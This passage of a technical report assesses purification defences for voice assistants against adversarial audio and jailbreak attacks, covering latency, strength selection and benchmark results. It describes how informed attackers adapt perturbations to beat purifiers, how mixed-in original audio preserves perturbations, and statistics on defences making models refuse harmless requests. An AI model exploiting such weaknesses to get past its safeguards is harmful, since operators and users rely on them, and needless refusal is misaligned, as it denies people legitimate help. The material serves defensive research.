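A streaming purifier with a real-time factor above 1 falls further behind as the user talks. The deepest version of Fu and colleagues' denoiser took 25 ms to process each 20 ms of audio on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, a real-time factor of 1.25. At that rate, it would be 1.25 seconds late by the end of a five-second request. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this version needs a faster processor for live use.

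Published real-time factors can be far too low for live use, because researchers often measure them on complete recordings, where the processor can work on many moments of sound at once. It cannot do this when the sound arrives bit by bit. *DarkStream* (2025), a study of a system that disguises speakers' voices, reports a real-time factor of at most 0.004 on complete recordings. In live use with 60 ms chunks, the system's delays exceeded the chunk and look-ahead by 3 to 24 ms. If that excess was computing time, the live real-time factor was 0.05 to 0.4, at least ten times the figure for complete recordings.

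The real-time factor also limits how many conversations one processor can serve. At 0.2, five conversations keep it fully busy, and if their frames arrive together, the last one waits 20 ms for its result instead of 4. Uberti and Malkani describe a similar problem at a larger scale. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI's engineers sent it a share of real voice traffic without letting users hear the replies. A supporting component reached its limit earlier than they had predicted from load tests, requests piled up, and the delays compounded. A purifier would add another component that could become overloaded in this way.

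Uberti and Malkani explain that a live system must deliver every frame on schedule, since any delay can become an audible pause. A purifier that usually takes 4 ms but occasionally takes 60 ms could disrupt a conversation more than one that always takes 10 ms. A tester should therefore time the purifier frame by frame, with the expected number of conversations running, and report the 95th percentile as well as the median.

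### How much delay a conversation tolerates

Linguists who time recorded conversations typically find gaps of around 200 ms between one speaker and the next. *DarkStream* puts the threshold for comfortable conversation at about 320 ms. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a looser limit of 500 ms for real-time interaction. Fu and colleagues cite 50 to 150 ms for internet calls and 100 to 200 ms for live speech recognition, but neither range includes the time to compose a reply.

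Most assistants with published response times already miss the 500 ms limit. In *M3-DuplexBench*, Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026) timed seven English full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak. Their average delays ranged from 0.32 to 2.99 seconds when users asked questions and from 0.58 to 4.92 seconds in casual conversation. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports about 0.30 seconds for its own full-duplex model. The next table shows how much longer users would wait with each of the two purifiers in the examples above.

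| System | Response time | Increase with streaming purifier (64 ms) | Increase with whole-utterance purifier (500 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuplexSLA | 0.30 s | 21% | 167% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, questions | 0.32 s | 20% | 156% |
| System with HiThink Turn | 0.625 s | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.12 s | 6% | 45% |
| DuplexCascade, questions | 2.99 s | 2% | 17% |

The response times in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they do show that a purifier's delay matters more as assistants get faster. OpenAI aims for GPT-Live to respond within a second, but Uberti and Malkani give no exact figure.

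The streaming purifier uses 13% of a 500 ms budget, and the whole-utterance purifier uses all of it before the model starts. With a 320 ms budget, they use 20% and 156%.

Some systems wait for sound far longer than the delay a streaming purifier would add. *DuplexCascade* (2026), the paper on the slowest system in the table, compared chunks of 0.3 to 1.8 seconds. Lengthening the chunks up to 1.2 seconds made the system better at judging when to speak, but every increase made it slower to reply. Its developers chose 0.6 seconds, thirty times the length of a 20 ms purifier frame.

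### Delays of published purifiers

The simplest purifiers add almost no delay. Some add noise to each sample, or round it, as it arrives. Averaging three samples requires waiting for one future sample, which takes 0.06 ms at 16 kHz.

A codec has to wait for each frame of audio to fill, so its frame length sets a minimum delay. Opus at its default settings uses 20 ms frames and 6.5 ms of look-ahead. Mimi, the neural codec inside the Moshi voice model, updates its codes 12.5 times a second, so each frame takes 80 ms to fill. The version of DAC in the earlier bitrate tests updates 50 times a second, so its frames are 20 ms, but a codec designed for complete recordings may also use sound from well after each frame. A low update rate helps to keep the bitrate low, so a codec that compresses heavily without harming transcription may add more delay.

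The table gives published or calculated delays for these and several denoisers. The figures for Stream.FM, DeepFilterNet3, DEMUCS and Diffusion Buffer come from Fu and colleagues. Those for small denoisers like the ones on earbuds come from *Wireless Hearables With Programmable Speech AI Accelerators* (2025).

| Purifier or similar system | Delay | Computing time included? | Share of 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
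| Added noise, rounding, short averages | under 0.1 ms | no | almost none |
| Small denoisers for wearable devices | about 25 ms | no | 5% |
| Opus, default settings | 26.5 ms | no | 5% |
| Stream.FM, a generative denoiser | 32 ms | no | 6% |
| DeepFilterNet3 | 40 ms | no | 8% |
| DEMUCS | 41 ms | no | 8% |
| Fu and colleagues' denoiser, medium depth, 20 ms of look-ahead | 78 ms | yes | 16% |
| Mimi | at least 80 ms | no | 16% |
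| DarkStream, no look-ahead | 84 ms | yes | 17% |
| Diffusion Buffer | 176 ms | no | 35% |
| DarkStream, 140 ms of look-ahead | 203 ms | yes | 41% |

Fu and colleagues' denoiser is a live version of RE-USE, the NVIDIA model that slightly improved transcription of speech from MRI scanners. The original RE-USE needs the whole recording, so the live version uses a different, smaller network. The delay applies to that smaller network, and the MRI results may not.

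None of these systems was designed to remove perturbations. DarkStream is a useful comparison because it encodes and rebuilds speech, much as a resynthesis purifier does. Diffusion Buffer removes ordinary noise, so its 176 ms is only a rough guide to the delay a live version of AudioPure would need.

### What a shorter delay costs

Fu and colleagues tested how a denoiser's look-ahead affects speech recognition, using 1,000 recordings with noise, echo, missing frequencies and other damage. Without a denoiser, the recogniser got 81.29% of the characters right. The medium-depth denoiser raised this to 83.10% with no look-ahead and to 84.62% with one 20 ms frame. A second frame added little. Making the network 50% deeper added about 7 ms of computing and raised accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

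An automatic rating of sound quality, by contrast, improved more with depth than with look-ahead. *Latency-Configurable Streaming Speech Enhancement via Asymmetric Temporal Padding* (2026) also found only a small gain in sound quality from waiting. When the same denoiser was trained for delays from 12.5 to 75 ms, its PESQ score rose only from 3.35 to 3.43. An operator who chose the look-ahead by sound quality could therefore cut 20 ms of look-ahead that would have prevented many errors. These gains were measured on damaged recordings, though, and a user in a quiet room may gain less from look-ahead.

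Each noise-removal step in a diffusion purifier is one run of the network, so every extra step adds delay. If a run takes 8 ms and frames are 20 ms long, two steps give a real-time factor of 0.8, but three give 1.2 and the purifier falls behind the incoming audio.

The operator can reduce the number of steps by removing the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps or by adding less noise. With larger steps, the network must reconstruct more of the speech at once, and where several sounds are plausible, its output tends towards a blurred average of them. Faint consonants are likely to suffer first. Adding less noise does less harm to ordinary speech, as in Kühne and colleagues' tests, where one step did less harm than two, but a stronger perturbation may survive it.

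Diffusion Buffer spreads its steps over time. It keeps the most recent frames in memory and runs the network once for each new frame, which cleans all the frames in memory a little further. A frame leaves once it has been in memory long enough. This keeps the computing load per frame low but delays the sound. A longer delay also gives the network more future sound to work with, so shortening it reduces quality, just as shortening the look-ahead does.

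### Defences that run the model more than once

Word-by-word voting with ROVER requires a transcript from every noisy copy of the request. Olivier and Raj chose 16 copies partly because a graphics processor can usually transcribe that many in one batch, which keeps the delay close to that of a single run. The processor still does 16 times the work, and an operator serving many users has to pay for it. Voting time grows faster than the number of copies, and Olivier and Raj consider more than 50 copies impractical.

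Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge that their defences, including activation patching, currently need three times the inference, plus a denoiser. They do not report the delay in seconds. The three runs are probably one on the original recording, one on the denoised copy and one with the replaced values. If so, the first two could run in parallel. The extra runs also only have to process the recording, not generate an answer, so the user's wait need not triple. If processing the recording took 100 ms, patching would add 100 to 200 ms, or 20% to 40% of a 500 ms budget, before counting the denoiser's delay.

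Patching also cannot begin until the user stops speaking, because it selects which internal values to replace by averaging their changes over the whole recording. An operator could fix that selection in advance, but would have to test whether patching still stops attacks.

Feng and colleagues timed two defences that do not alter the audio, a guard model and a defensive prompt, on ten open audio-language models. The guard model took 136 ms per request, which is 27% of a 500 ms budget and more than twice the delay of the streaming purifier in the example. Among requests that all ten models answered, total time averaged 6.345 seconds with no defence, 6.573 with the guard model and 4.453 with the defensive prompt.

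These totals are poor estimates of what users would experience because they cover different requests in each condition (23 with no defence, 14 with the guard and only two with the prompt) and include the time another language model took to grade the answers. Most of the remaining difference comes from the length of the answers, which averaged 276 tokens (word fragments) with no defence, 296 with the guard and 222 with the prompt. The models took about 19 ms per token both with and without the guard, so the guard's own 0.136 seconds is the best estimate of its delay. Feng and colleagues timed complete answers, while a person in conversation mainly notices the wait for the first word. They did not test a purifier or a full-duplex system.

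### Errors that appear only in live sound

A purifier can do more damage to live sound than to the same sound in a file. Many denoisers keep a memory of earlier sound and update it with each chunk. If a chunk includes look-ahead, the denoiser may add that sound to its memory and then process it again in the next chunk. *Latency-Configurable Streaming Speech Enhancement via Asymmetric Temporal Padding* identifies this problem and solves it by updating the memory only with sound that is no longer look-ahead. The output then matches what the denoiser would produce from a complete recording.

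Other purifiers have to change their method for live use. A spectral gate that normally sets its thresholds from a whole recording must instead estimate the background from the sound so far. Its errors will probably be worst on the first word, which is the only word in requests such as "stop". Codecs that treat each chunk as a separate recording can also produce clicks or gaps where the chunks meet, and a boundary that falls in the 10 ms burst of a "t" could spoil the consonant. A tester can detect such damage by purifying the same recordings live and as whole files, transcribing both versions, and comparing the word error rates.

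When a user talks over the assistant, the purifier also makes the interruption reach the model later, so the assistant keeps talking for longer. In Fukuda and colleagues' question tests, models took between 1.28 and 2.91 seconds to stop, so another 64 ms would lengthen that by only 2% to 5%.

A whole-utterance purifier would do much worse. In an experiment with HiThink Turn, developers let the assistant act as soon as the user's words made an interruption clear, instead of waiting for a complete request. The share of interruptions it handled successfully rose from 89% to 98%, and the average decision time fell from 3.380 to 1.322 seconds. A purifier that holds back the audio until the user has finished speaking would prevent this early decision.

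A purifier may also make it harder for the assistant to tell whether the user has finished speaking, because added noise fills the pauses and a denoiser might delete the quiet "um" that signals that the user will continue. In casual conversation, Moshi began to speak at 73.1% of the points where the other person had finished and at 25.5% of the pauses where they had not. The assistant would leave more people waiting if purification lowered the first figure, and interrupt people more if it raised the second.

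The average response time alone can hide the delay a purifier adds. Fukuda and colleagues leave unanswered turns out of the average, so a purifier that made a model miss its slowest turns would appear to speed it up. A model that started talking too early would also look faster. The tester should therefore run the same conversations with and without the live purifier and report four figures for each: the response time, the share of finished turns that got a reply, the share of pauses that the assistant interrupted, and how long the assistant took to stop when the user interrupted.

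## Choosing how strong the purification may be

An operator can choose only one purification strength at a time, and that choice affects how many words the assistant gets wrong, how much voices are flattened, how many sounds go missing and sometimes how long the user waits. The operator needs a setting that keeps each of these problems tolerable and still stops enough attacks to make purification worthwhile.

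### A limit for each task

The simplest rule is to set a maximum loss for every benign task and then compare security only among the settings that respect all the limits:

best setting = the one with the lowest attack success rate, among settings where loss on each task ≤ limit for that task

In practice this takes five steps.

1. List the tasks that users need, and set a limit for each before running any test.
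2. Run the purifier at several strengths, including zero, and measure each loss with its margin of error.
3. Rule out every strength whose loss could exceed a limit, going by the upper end of the interval and not the average.
4. Among the remaining strengths, choose the one that stops the most attacks. If two differ by no more than chance, take the weaker.
5. Measure the chosen strength again on fresh recordings.

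The third step matters because a small test produces wide intervals. Suppose the limit is a one-point rise in word error rate (WER), and a test measures a rise of 0.6 points, plus or minus 0.7. The true rise could be as high as 1.3 points, so the setting has not passed yet. If operators accepted any loss that chance could explain, a purifier would pass more easily when tested on few recordings than on many.

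The fifth step is to test the chosen setting on new recordings. The best of ten settings usually owes some of its lead to chance, and it will look a little worse on recordings that weren't used to choose it. Ivry's compression study separated selection from testing in this way. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, which covers the related problem of recognising fake speech, does the same. It selects the purifier's settings with 500 fake and 500 genuine recordings, then tests them with 600 other fake recordings and 600 genuine ones.

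That study picks its settings by a weighted sum instead of limits:

total = error on ordinary recordings + λ × error on attacked recordings

The weight λ is how much an error on an attacked recording counts relative to an error on an ordinary one, and the study sets it to 1. A weighted sum is convenient because it always produces a winner, but a large enough gain in security can outweigh any amount of damage to ordinary recordings. With one of the study's three detectors, rounding the samples nearly quadrupled the error on ordinary recordings, from 2.17% to 8.33%. The sum still fell from 50.85 to 36.48 (lower is better), so this purifier ranks well above no defence. A limit of, say, two percentage points on the increase in ordinary error would have ruled it out.

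Under a fixed limit, a loss of 0.9 points can count as harmless and one of 1.1 as unacceptable, although no user could tell them apart. An operator should therefore check what the next strength up would gain. If the gain seems worth the extra loss, the limit was too strict, and the operator should relax it for every candidate purifier, not just the favourite.

### Why the most fragile task decides

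Every request gets the same treatment, so whichever needed task breaks first caps the strength for all of them.

The figures in the next table are invented. The last two columns give the share of listening lost, the measure introduced earlier of how much a purifier reduces the model's use of the sound.

| Strength | Attack success | Rise in WER | Emotion lost | Environmental sound lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
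| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.3 points | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.8 points | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.8 points | 22% | 40% |
| 4 | 7% | 4.5 points | 45% | 65% |

Three products could use the same model and purifier and still need different settings:

| Product | Limits | Strongest setting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation tool | WER 1 point | 2 |
| Companion | WER 2 points, emotion 5% | 1 |
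| Home speaker, commands only | WER 2 points | 3 |
| Home speaker that also identifies alarms | WER 2 points, sound 10% | 1 |

A dictation tool only needs to get the words right. Someone who dictates 3,000 words a day would have 30 more errors to correct for every percentage point that purification adds to the word error rate. The tool doesn't use a tremble in the voice or a beep in the background, so purification can remove them without limit.

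A companion, an assistant that people talk to for company, can often work out a sentence with a wrong word in it, but it fails at its main job if it answers a crying user cheerfully. The limit on how much emotional information may be lost is therefore strict, and it determines the setting, even though the words would still be recognizable after much stronger purification.

The home speaker mostly receives short commands, and a user who gets the wrong timer can repeat the request. Strength 3 is therefore acceptable until the manufacturer adds a feature that identifies alarms. The strength must then drop to 1, which raises attack success from 8% to 35% for everyone who uses the speaker, including people who never ask it to identify a sound.

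Whether a task behind one request in a hundred should decide everyone's security depends on how much harm failure would do, not on how often people make the request. An operator could reasonably set no limit for naming songs and a strict one for smoke alarms. It could also withdraw sound identification and have the assistant tell users so, which is safer than keeping a feature that has stopped working without users knowing.

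The limits should also hold for each group of speakers. Djanibekov and colleagues write that adding noise inevitably makes a model perform worse. The loss can be much larger for some speakers than for others, so a limit on the average could hide serious losses for some groups. There should also be a limit on delay, although delay often depends more on the type of purifier than on its strength.

### How quickly more noise stops helping

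The rule is to choose the strength that stops the most attacks, which is not necessarily the highest allowed. Peri and colleagues provide the clearest example because they tested added noise at four levels.

The researchers trained four models, each joining a speech encoder to one of two language models, Flan-T5 or Mistral. Fifteen speakers of American English read 180 harmful questions aloud, and each question was recorded at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings. The researchers then computed a perturbation for each recording that a model had answered safely. They used another language model, Claude 2.1, to judge the replies, and counted an attack as a success only if the reply was unsafe and relevant to the question.

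That definition can overstate how well a purifier works. If noise makes the model mishear a harmful question and answer a different one, the reply is irrelevant and the attack counts as stopped. Only a test on harmless questions can show whether the model still understands people, so the researchers asked it 100 harmless questions in synthetic speech and counted the helpful answers.

The next table gives both results for the Mistral model with the most safety training.

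| Noise level | Attack success | Helpful answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.9% | 81 |
| 60 dB | 5.8% | 73 |
| 48 dB | 1.4% | not measured |
| 30 dB | 2.2% | 69 |
| 24 dB | 2.2% | not measured |

Noise at 60 dB has a millionth of the power of the speech, and it stopped almost every attack. Noise at 48 dB stopped a few more. Noise at 24 dB is 250 times more powerful than at 48 dB, but it stopped no more attacks. The percentages fit 8, 2, 3 and 3 successes out of about 139 attacks, so the apparent rise from 1.4% to 2.2% probably comes from a single recording. The other three models show a similar pattern, with attack success rates of 4.4% or less at 48 dB and below.

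The remaining 2% may have little to do with the perturbations. In a separate check, the researchers added plain noise at 30 dB to unperturbed harmful recordings. The same model gave a harmful answer to 7.3% of them in at least one of three tries, or about 2.5% per try if the tries were independent, which is close to the success rate left after the defence. The model apparently gives a harmful answer now and then whatever the noise level, so adding more noise will not prevent these failures.

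SpeechGPT, a public model, did worse in the same check. It gave a harmful answer in at least one of three tries for 20.3% of the recordings with noise at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB. So an operator should also run unperturbed harmful requests through the purifier to check whether the altered sound makes refusals less reliable.

The helpfulness figures are harder to interpret. All three models in that test gave fewer helpful answers with noise, with drops of 7 to 12 out of 100. But noise at 60 dB is barely above the rounding error of a normal digital recording, so it is odd that the models gave 7 to 9 fewer helpful answers at that level. One model even did slightly better at 30 dB, where the noise is louder, than at 60 dB. With 100 questions, an unpaired difference has a margin of about 11 points, so some of each drop is likely to be chance. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain why all six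 comparisons went the same way, although they are not independent, because the three models answered the same questions.

In Peri and colleagues' tests, the weakest model's helpful answers fell from 42 to 30, a loss of more than a quarter. They report a loss of no more than 15%, which is true only of their two stronger models.

If an operator had set a limit of ten lost answers per 100 for the model in the table, 60 dB would appear to meet it with a loss of 8, but given the margin of error the true loss could easily be above 10. At 30 dB the loss is 12, which exceeds the limit. The strength with the lowest attack success, 48 dB, has no helpfulness figure. The obvious next step is to test 48 dB with perhaps a thousand harmless questions, along with noise fainter than the 60 dB level, since the weakest noise in the study already produced most of the drop in attack success.

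*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* tests the diffusion purifier AudioPure at one, two and three noise steps. Without AudioPure, the equal error rate was 1.25% on genuine recordings and 69.35% on attacked ones.

| Noise steps | Equal error rate, genuine | Equal error rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% |
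| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% |

Every step after the first made both columns worse. Once the purifier has destroyed the perturbation in an attacked recording, further purification only adds errors. When the weakest setting tested is best on both measures, the tester probably started with too strong a setting.

### Three simple purifiers compared

An operator can usually choose among several types of purifier, and each combination of type and strength is a candidate for the rule. Before testing their own defence, Jin and colleagues compared three simple purifiers. One added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 14 dB for speech of ordinary level), one smoothed the waveform over a very short window, and one downsampled the audio from 16 to 14 kHz and then restored the original rate.

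They ran six kinds of attack, mostly based on 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. Three of the attacks alter the sound, and three rely on the wording or on text placed before the request. A language model decided which attacks succeeded. The table shows the attack results alongside the word error rates and judge scores from their test of ordinary use, for the two models that have all three.

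| Model and defence | Average attack success | WER | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, none | 52.5% | 6.85% | 6.25 |
| Qwen2-Audio, noise | 21.1% | 12.14% | 5.65 |
| Qwen2-Audio, smoothing | 29.0% | 8.72% | 5.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, downsampling | 24.1% | 7.85% | 5.85 |
| Lyra-Base, none | 29.0% | 9.03% | 2.81 |
| Lyra-Base, noise | 14.3% | 10.99% | 2.86 |
| Lyra-Base, smoothing | 21.4% | 9.23% | 2.81 |
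| Lyra-Base, downsampling | 24.2% | 9.10% | 2.83 |

On Qwen2-Audio, noise stopped the most attacks but added 5.3 points to the word error rate. Downsampling stopped nearly as many and added one point. With limits of two points on word errors and half a point on the judge score, only downsampling qualifies. Smoothing did worse than downsampling on all three measures, so it would not be the best choice for this model under any limits.

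Much of this is reversed on Lyra-Base. Downsampling barely harmed transcription but cut attack success by only 4.8 points, while noise halved it. Smoothing stopped more attacks than downsampling did. Noise raised the word error rate by 1.96 points on average, which is within a two-point limit but could exceed it once the operator allows for the margin of error.

Lyra-Base's judge scores hardly changed, and the noisy version scored slightly above the undefended one. This is only weak evidence that noise is harmless, because a model that averages 2.81 out of 10 is already giving mostly poor answers and its score has little room to fall.

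For the other two models, the researchers measured attack success and judge scores but not word errors. All three purifiers lowered attack success on LLaMA-Omni from 48.2% to between 38% and 40%, and noise lowered its judge score the most, from 4.95 to 4.67. On Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave by far the best answers of the four, smoothing stopped the most attacks, lowering average attack success from 36.9% to 24.0%, and none of the purifiers noticeably changed its judge score.

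The choice of purifier does not carry over from one model to another. It may not carry over to the next version of the same model either, so an operator should repeat the test after every update. The figures come from single runs without error bars. A one-point rise in word errors on 500 clips, as with downsampling on Qwen2-Audio, is about the size of the margin of error.

### Attacks that no strength will stop

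The average of 52.5% hides a sharp split. Averaging the three attacks on the sound separately from the other three gives this for Qwen2-Audio:

| Defence | Attacks that alter the sound | Attacks that rely on words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 31.3% |
| Noise | 11.8% | 30.5% |
| Smoothing | 27.7% | 30.4% |
| Downsampling | 18.0% | 30.2% |

Purification worked well against the attacks it was meant for but had no measurable effect on others. Spoken persuasion, in which the speaker argues the model into helping, succeeded 47.6% of the time without a defence and between 45.5% and 50.3% of the time with a purifier. Out of 145 persuasive requests, that is about three fewer successes with the best purifier and four more with the worst. On Qwen2.5-Omni, persuasion succeeded 77.9% of the time without a defence and more than 83% of the time with any of the three purifiers. Purification clearly did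 not help there, though the increase could be due to chance.

The benefit depends on which attacks an operator faces. The published average gives each of the six attacks equal weight. If nine attackers in ten relied on words, noise would cut the success rate on Qwen2-Audio by about 7 points instead of 31, and users would still see the same increase in word errors.

Purification helps even less when the attacker knows about the purifier. Jin and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-Omni by letting the attacker prepare for each defence. The original attack succeeded 78.1% of the time with no defence and 54% to 57% of the time against the simple purifiers. Once the attacker had prepared, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every one of them, so the purifiers lowered the success rate by at most 8 points, down from 22 to 24. Preparing for the smoothing even made the attack stronger, perhaps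 because practising against a disturbance makes a perturbation more robust in general.

Peri and colleagues saw a similar drop. With noise at 24 dB, attacks on one of their models succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker did not know about the noise and 68.2% when the attacker did. They stopped each attack after 100 attempts to improve it, and they expect an attacker who made more attempts to succeed more often.

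The noise still forced the informed attacker to use a much louder perturbation. It rose from about 60 dB below the speech, which is very hard to hear, to about 10 dB below it, which is plainly audible. A loud hiss would be a problem for someone trying to hijack other people's devices from a loudspeaker in a café, because the owners would hear it, but not for someone trying to jailbreak the assistant on their own phone. An operator worried mainly about hijacking can therefore reasonably give the purifier more credit than one worried about jailbreaks.

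The ranking of purifiers can also change when attackers know about the defences. In the study of fake-speech detection, the paper's own purifier beat simple rounding on one detector when attackers didn't know, with a total of 5.61 to rounding's 9.58 (lower is better). When attackers did know, rounding did better, with 20.00 to the purifier's 25.00. The second test used only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings and one type of attack, so the new ranking is uncertain, but both defences clearly did much worse. In the fourth step of the rule, the operator should therefore use the attack success rate against an informed attacker where that figure is available.

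### What each stopped attack costs

A setting can stay within every limit and still not be worth using if attacks are rare. The formula from the first section measures this trade-off as extra word errors per attack stopped.

For downsampling on Qwen2-Audio, the rise in word errors is one point and the cut in attack success is 28.4 points. With ten-word requests and one attack in 10,000 requests, the price is

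(10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.284) ≈ 3,500 word errors

The same calculation for noise gives about 16,800. But an operator choosing between noise and downsampling should compare them directly. Noise stops 3 more attacks in every 100 than downsampling does and raises the word error rate by 4.29 points more, so each additional attack stopped adds far more word errors than the average suggests.

| Change | Price at 1 attack in 10,000 | Price at 1 attack in 100 |
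|---|---|---|
| From no purifier to downsampling | 3,500 | 35 |
| From no purifier to noise | 16,800 | 168 |
| From downsampling to noise | 143,000 | 1,430 |

Suppose stopping one attack is worth 5,000 word errors to the operator. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, downsampling is worth the errors it causes and noise is not. If one in 100 is an attack, noise adds 1,430 errors for each attack it stops beyond those that downsampling stops, so noise is the better choice. An operator whose assistant only reads out recipes might accept only 1,000 errors per attack stopped. That operator would use no purifier if one request in 10,000 were an attack, and downsampling if one in 100 were.

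Nobody knows the share of attacks precisely, so it helps to turn the formula around and ask at what share each change starts to pay:

break-even share = (words per request × rise in WER) ÷ (cut in attack success × value of stopping one attack)

If one attack counts as 5,000 word errors, downsampling is worthwhile once more than about one request in 14,000 is an attack. Switching from downsampling to noise is worthwhile only above about one in 350. An operator who believes the true share is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 doesn't need a better estimate, because downsampling is the right choice across that range.

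These estimates of word errors per attack stopped are rough, especially in the last row of the table. The 3-point difference between noise and downsampling has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, even if the attack results are independent of each other. At one attack in 10,000, stopping each additional attack could therefore cause anywhere from about 80,000 to more than 800,000 word errors. Even the low end is far above 5,000, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. At one in 100, the range is about 800 to more than 8,000, so the choice between noise and downsampling is open.

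Weighing word errors against attacks can also favour a purification method that a limit on errors rules out. At an attack rate of one in 100, the weighing favours noise, but noise breaks a two-point limit on word errors. The limit should take priority because the weighing counts total errors and ignores how they are distributed among users. A million users who each repeat one sentence a month produce the same total as a few thousand who can hardly use the assistant, and only the limits protect the second group.

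The formula also applies to defences that leave the audio unchanged, which are the alternatives if a purifier seems to degrade ordinary use too much. Feng and colleagues tested two on ten open models. A guard model cut average attack success from 24.5% to 16.5% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 30.7%. A defensive prompt cut attack success to 6.4% and raised refusals to 46.1%. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the guard causes about 17,000 extra refusals for each attack it stops, and the prompt causes about 16,000.

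Those numbers are close to the 16,800 word errors for noise, but a refusal loses the user's whole request, while many word errors change nothing. However, the harmless requests came from a jailbreak benchmark, and the models refused 17.1% of them even with no defence. An assistant that refused one in six ordinary requests would have few users, so the extra refusals are probably much rarer in daily use than in this test. The prompt also helped against harmful requests wrapped in a story, which no purifier can stop. The models complied with 37.6% of these without a defence and roughly 10% with the prompt.

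## Lowering the cost when it exceeds the budget

If every purification strength that stops enough attacks also breaks one of the operator's limits, the operator can try to make the same purification less harmful to ordinary requests. The remedies range from adding one line of code to retraining the model. Several let part of the original recording reach the model, and part of the attacker's perturbation may come with it.

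### Mixing some of the original back in

The cheapest remedy is to blend the denoised recording with the original:

mixed = (1 − w) × denoised + w × original

The weight w on the original audio runs from 0 (only the denoised audio) to 1 (only the original). Speech keeps roughly its full strength because both versions contain it. The denoiser's artifacts exist only in the denoised version, so mixing multiplies their amplitude by 1 − w. The noise returns at about w times its original amplitude.

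Iwamoto and colleagues tried this on the CHiME-4 recordings from buses, cafés and streets. Their denoiser raised the WavLM recogniser's word error rate from 4.8% to 9.4%. Mixing with w = 0.6 required no retraining and lowered the rate to 4.3%, slightly better than with no denoiser. On simulated recordings, the rate was 8.4% without the denoiser, 12.3% with it and 6.4% after mixing with w = 0.5.

The best weight differs between recordings. Cui, Cui and colleagues tested eleven weights on simulated CHiME-4 recordings in *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (2025), using the DCCRN denoiser and the small version of Whisper.

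| Weight of the original | WER |
|---|---|
| 0 (denoised only) | 12.07% |
| 0.1 | 11.16% |
| 0.2 | 9.14% |
| 0.5 | 8.54% |
| 0.9 | 8.61% |
| 1 (original only) | 7.51% |

No mixture did as well as the original recording, but a weight of 0.2 already recovered nearly two thirds of the loss.

Cui and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the weight for each recording by comparing the original and denoised versions. They tested it with Whisper large-v3 and a different denoiser, FRCRN. The word error rate was 4.66% on the original recordings, 6.19% after denoising, 4.51% with a single weight for all recordings, and 4.25% with the weights the network chose. With Whisper small, the same denoiser raised the rate from 8.78% to 12.66%, and the network lowered it to 9.11%, still above the original rate.

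Neither study included an attack, and there seems to be no published test of whether a perturbation survives mixing. The formula suggests that it often would, because even if the denoiser removed the perturbation completely, the mixture would contain it at w times its original amplitude. That is a reduction of only 4 dB at w = 0.6, compared with 14 dB at w = 0.2. Mixing had a similar effect on ordinary noise in Iwamoto and colleagues' simulated recordings. The denoiser alone lowered the noise by 17 dB relative to the speech, but after mixing with w = 0.5 the reduction was only 6 dB.

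A reduction of 4 dB is unlikely to stop a strong attack. Djanibekov and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 0.05 per sample, which a weight of 0.6 would reduce to 0.03. Jin and colleagues set that limit for an attack that succeeded 80.8% of the time on undefended Qwen2-Audio. They computed their perturbation at that size, so a larger one scaled down to 0.03 by mixing might work less well. But an attacker who knew about the mixing could account for it when computing the perturbation. A weight of 0.2 is a more sensible starting point, because the attacker would need a perturbation with five times the amplitude for the same effect.

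Choosing the weight for each recording creates another weakness. One training target for Cui and colleagues' network was an automatic rating of sound quality from 1 to 5, converted to a weight by (rating − 1) ÷ 4, so a recording rated 4 would get a weight of 0.75. A perturbation too faint to hear would barely lower the rating, so the recordings that most need purification would get the least. An operator using such a network would need to cap the weight.

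### Altering only some frequency bands

Mixing treats all frequencies alike, but Jin and colleagues' defence, ALMGuard, adds its fixed, computed pattern to only 48 of the 128 mel bins. The pattern is meant to make the model refuse, whereas a purifier destroys the perturbation, but both can damage ordinary speech in the same way.

To choose the bins, Jin and colleagues took 50 harmful recordings and applied three kinds of attack to them. For each bin, they computed how strongly a small change would push the model towards the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request" and how strongly the same change would disturb Whisper's transcription. They averaged both figures over time and over the recordings, then took the ratio described earlier. The bins with the highest ratios form the mask. The next table shows the mask's effect on Qwen2-Audio.

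| Measure | No defence | Pattern on all 128 bins | Pattern on 48 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 6.85% | 26.85% | 8.70% |
| Judge score | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.69 |
| Success of attacks that add a noise segment | 86.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Success of attacks that perturb the whole recording | 80.8% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Success of attacks that reword the request | 45.0% | 27.5% | 34.9% |

The mask removed 18 of the 20 points that the full pattern had added to the word error rate. It did not weaken the defence against attacks on the sound, but attacks that used rewording succeeded 7 points more often.

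Jin and colleagues also tried to protect speech without a mask, by penalising the pattern during training whenever it disturbed transcription, but this lowered the word error rate only from 26.85% to 24.73%. Limiting the pattern to certain bins worked far better. With only 16 bins, the rate was 7.61%, and attacks that perturbed the whole recording still succeeded only 12.5% of the time. An operator concerned only with hidden signals might therefore prefer 16 bins to 48.

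If the limits were a two-point rise in word errors and a half-point drop in the judge score, the 48-bin version would narrowly fail, because it adds 1.85 points of word errors but lowers the judge score by 0.56. Jin and colleagues call this loss negligible. Mild downsampling did slightly less harm on both measures but left average attack success at 24.1%, compared with 16.1% for ALMGuard.

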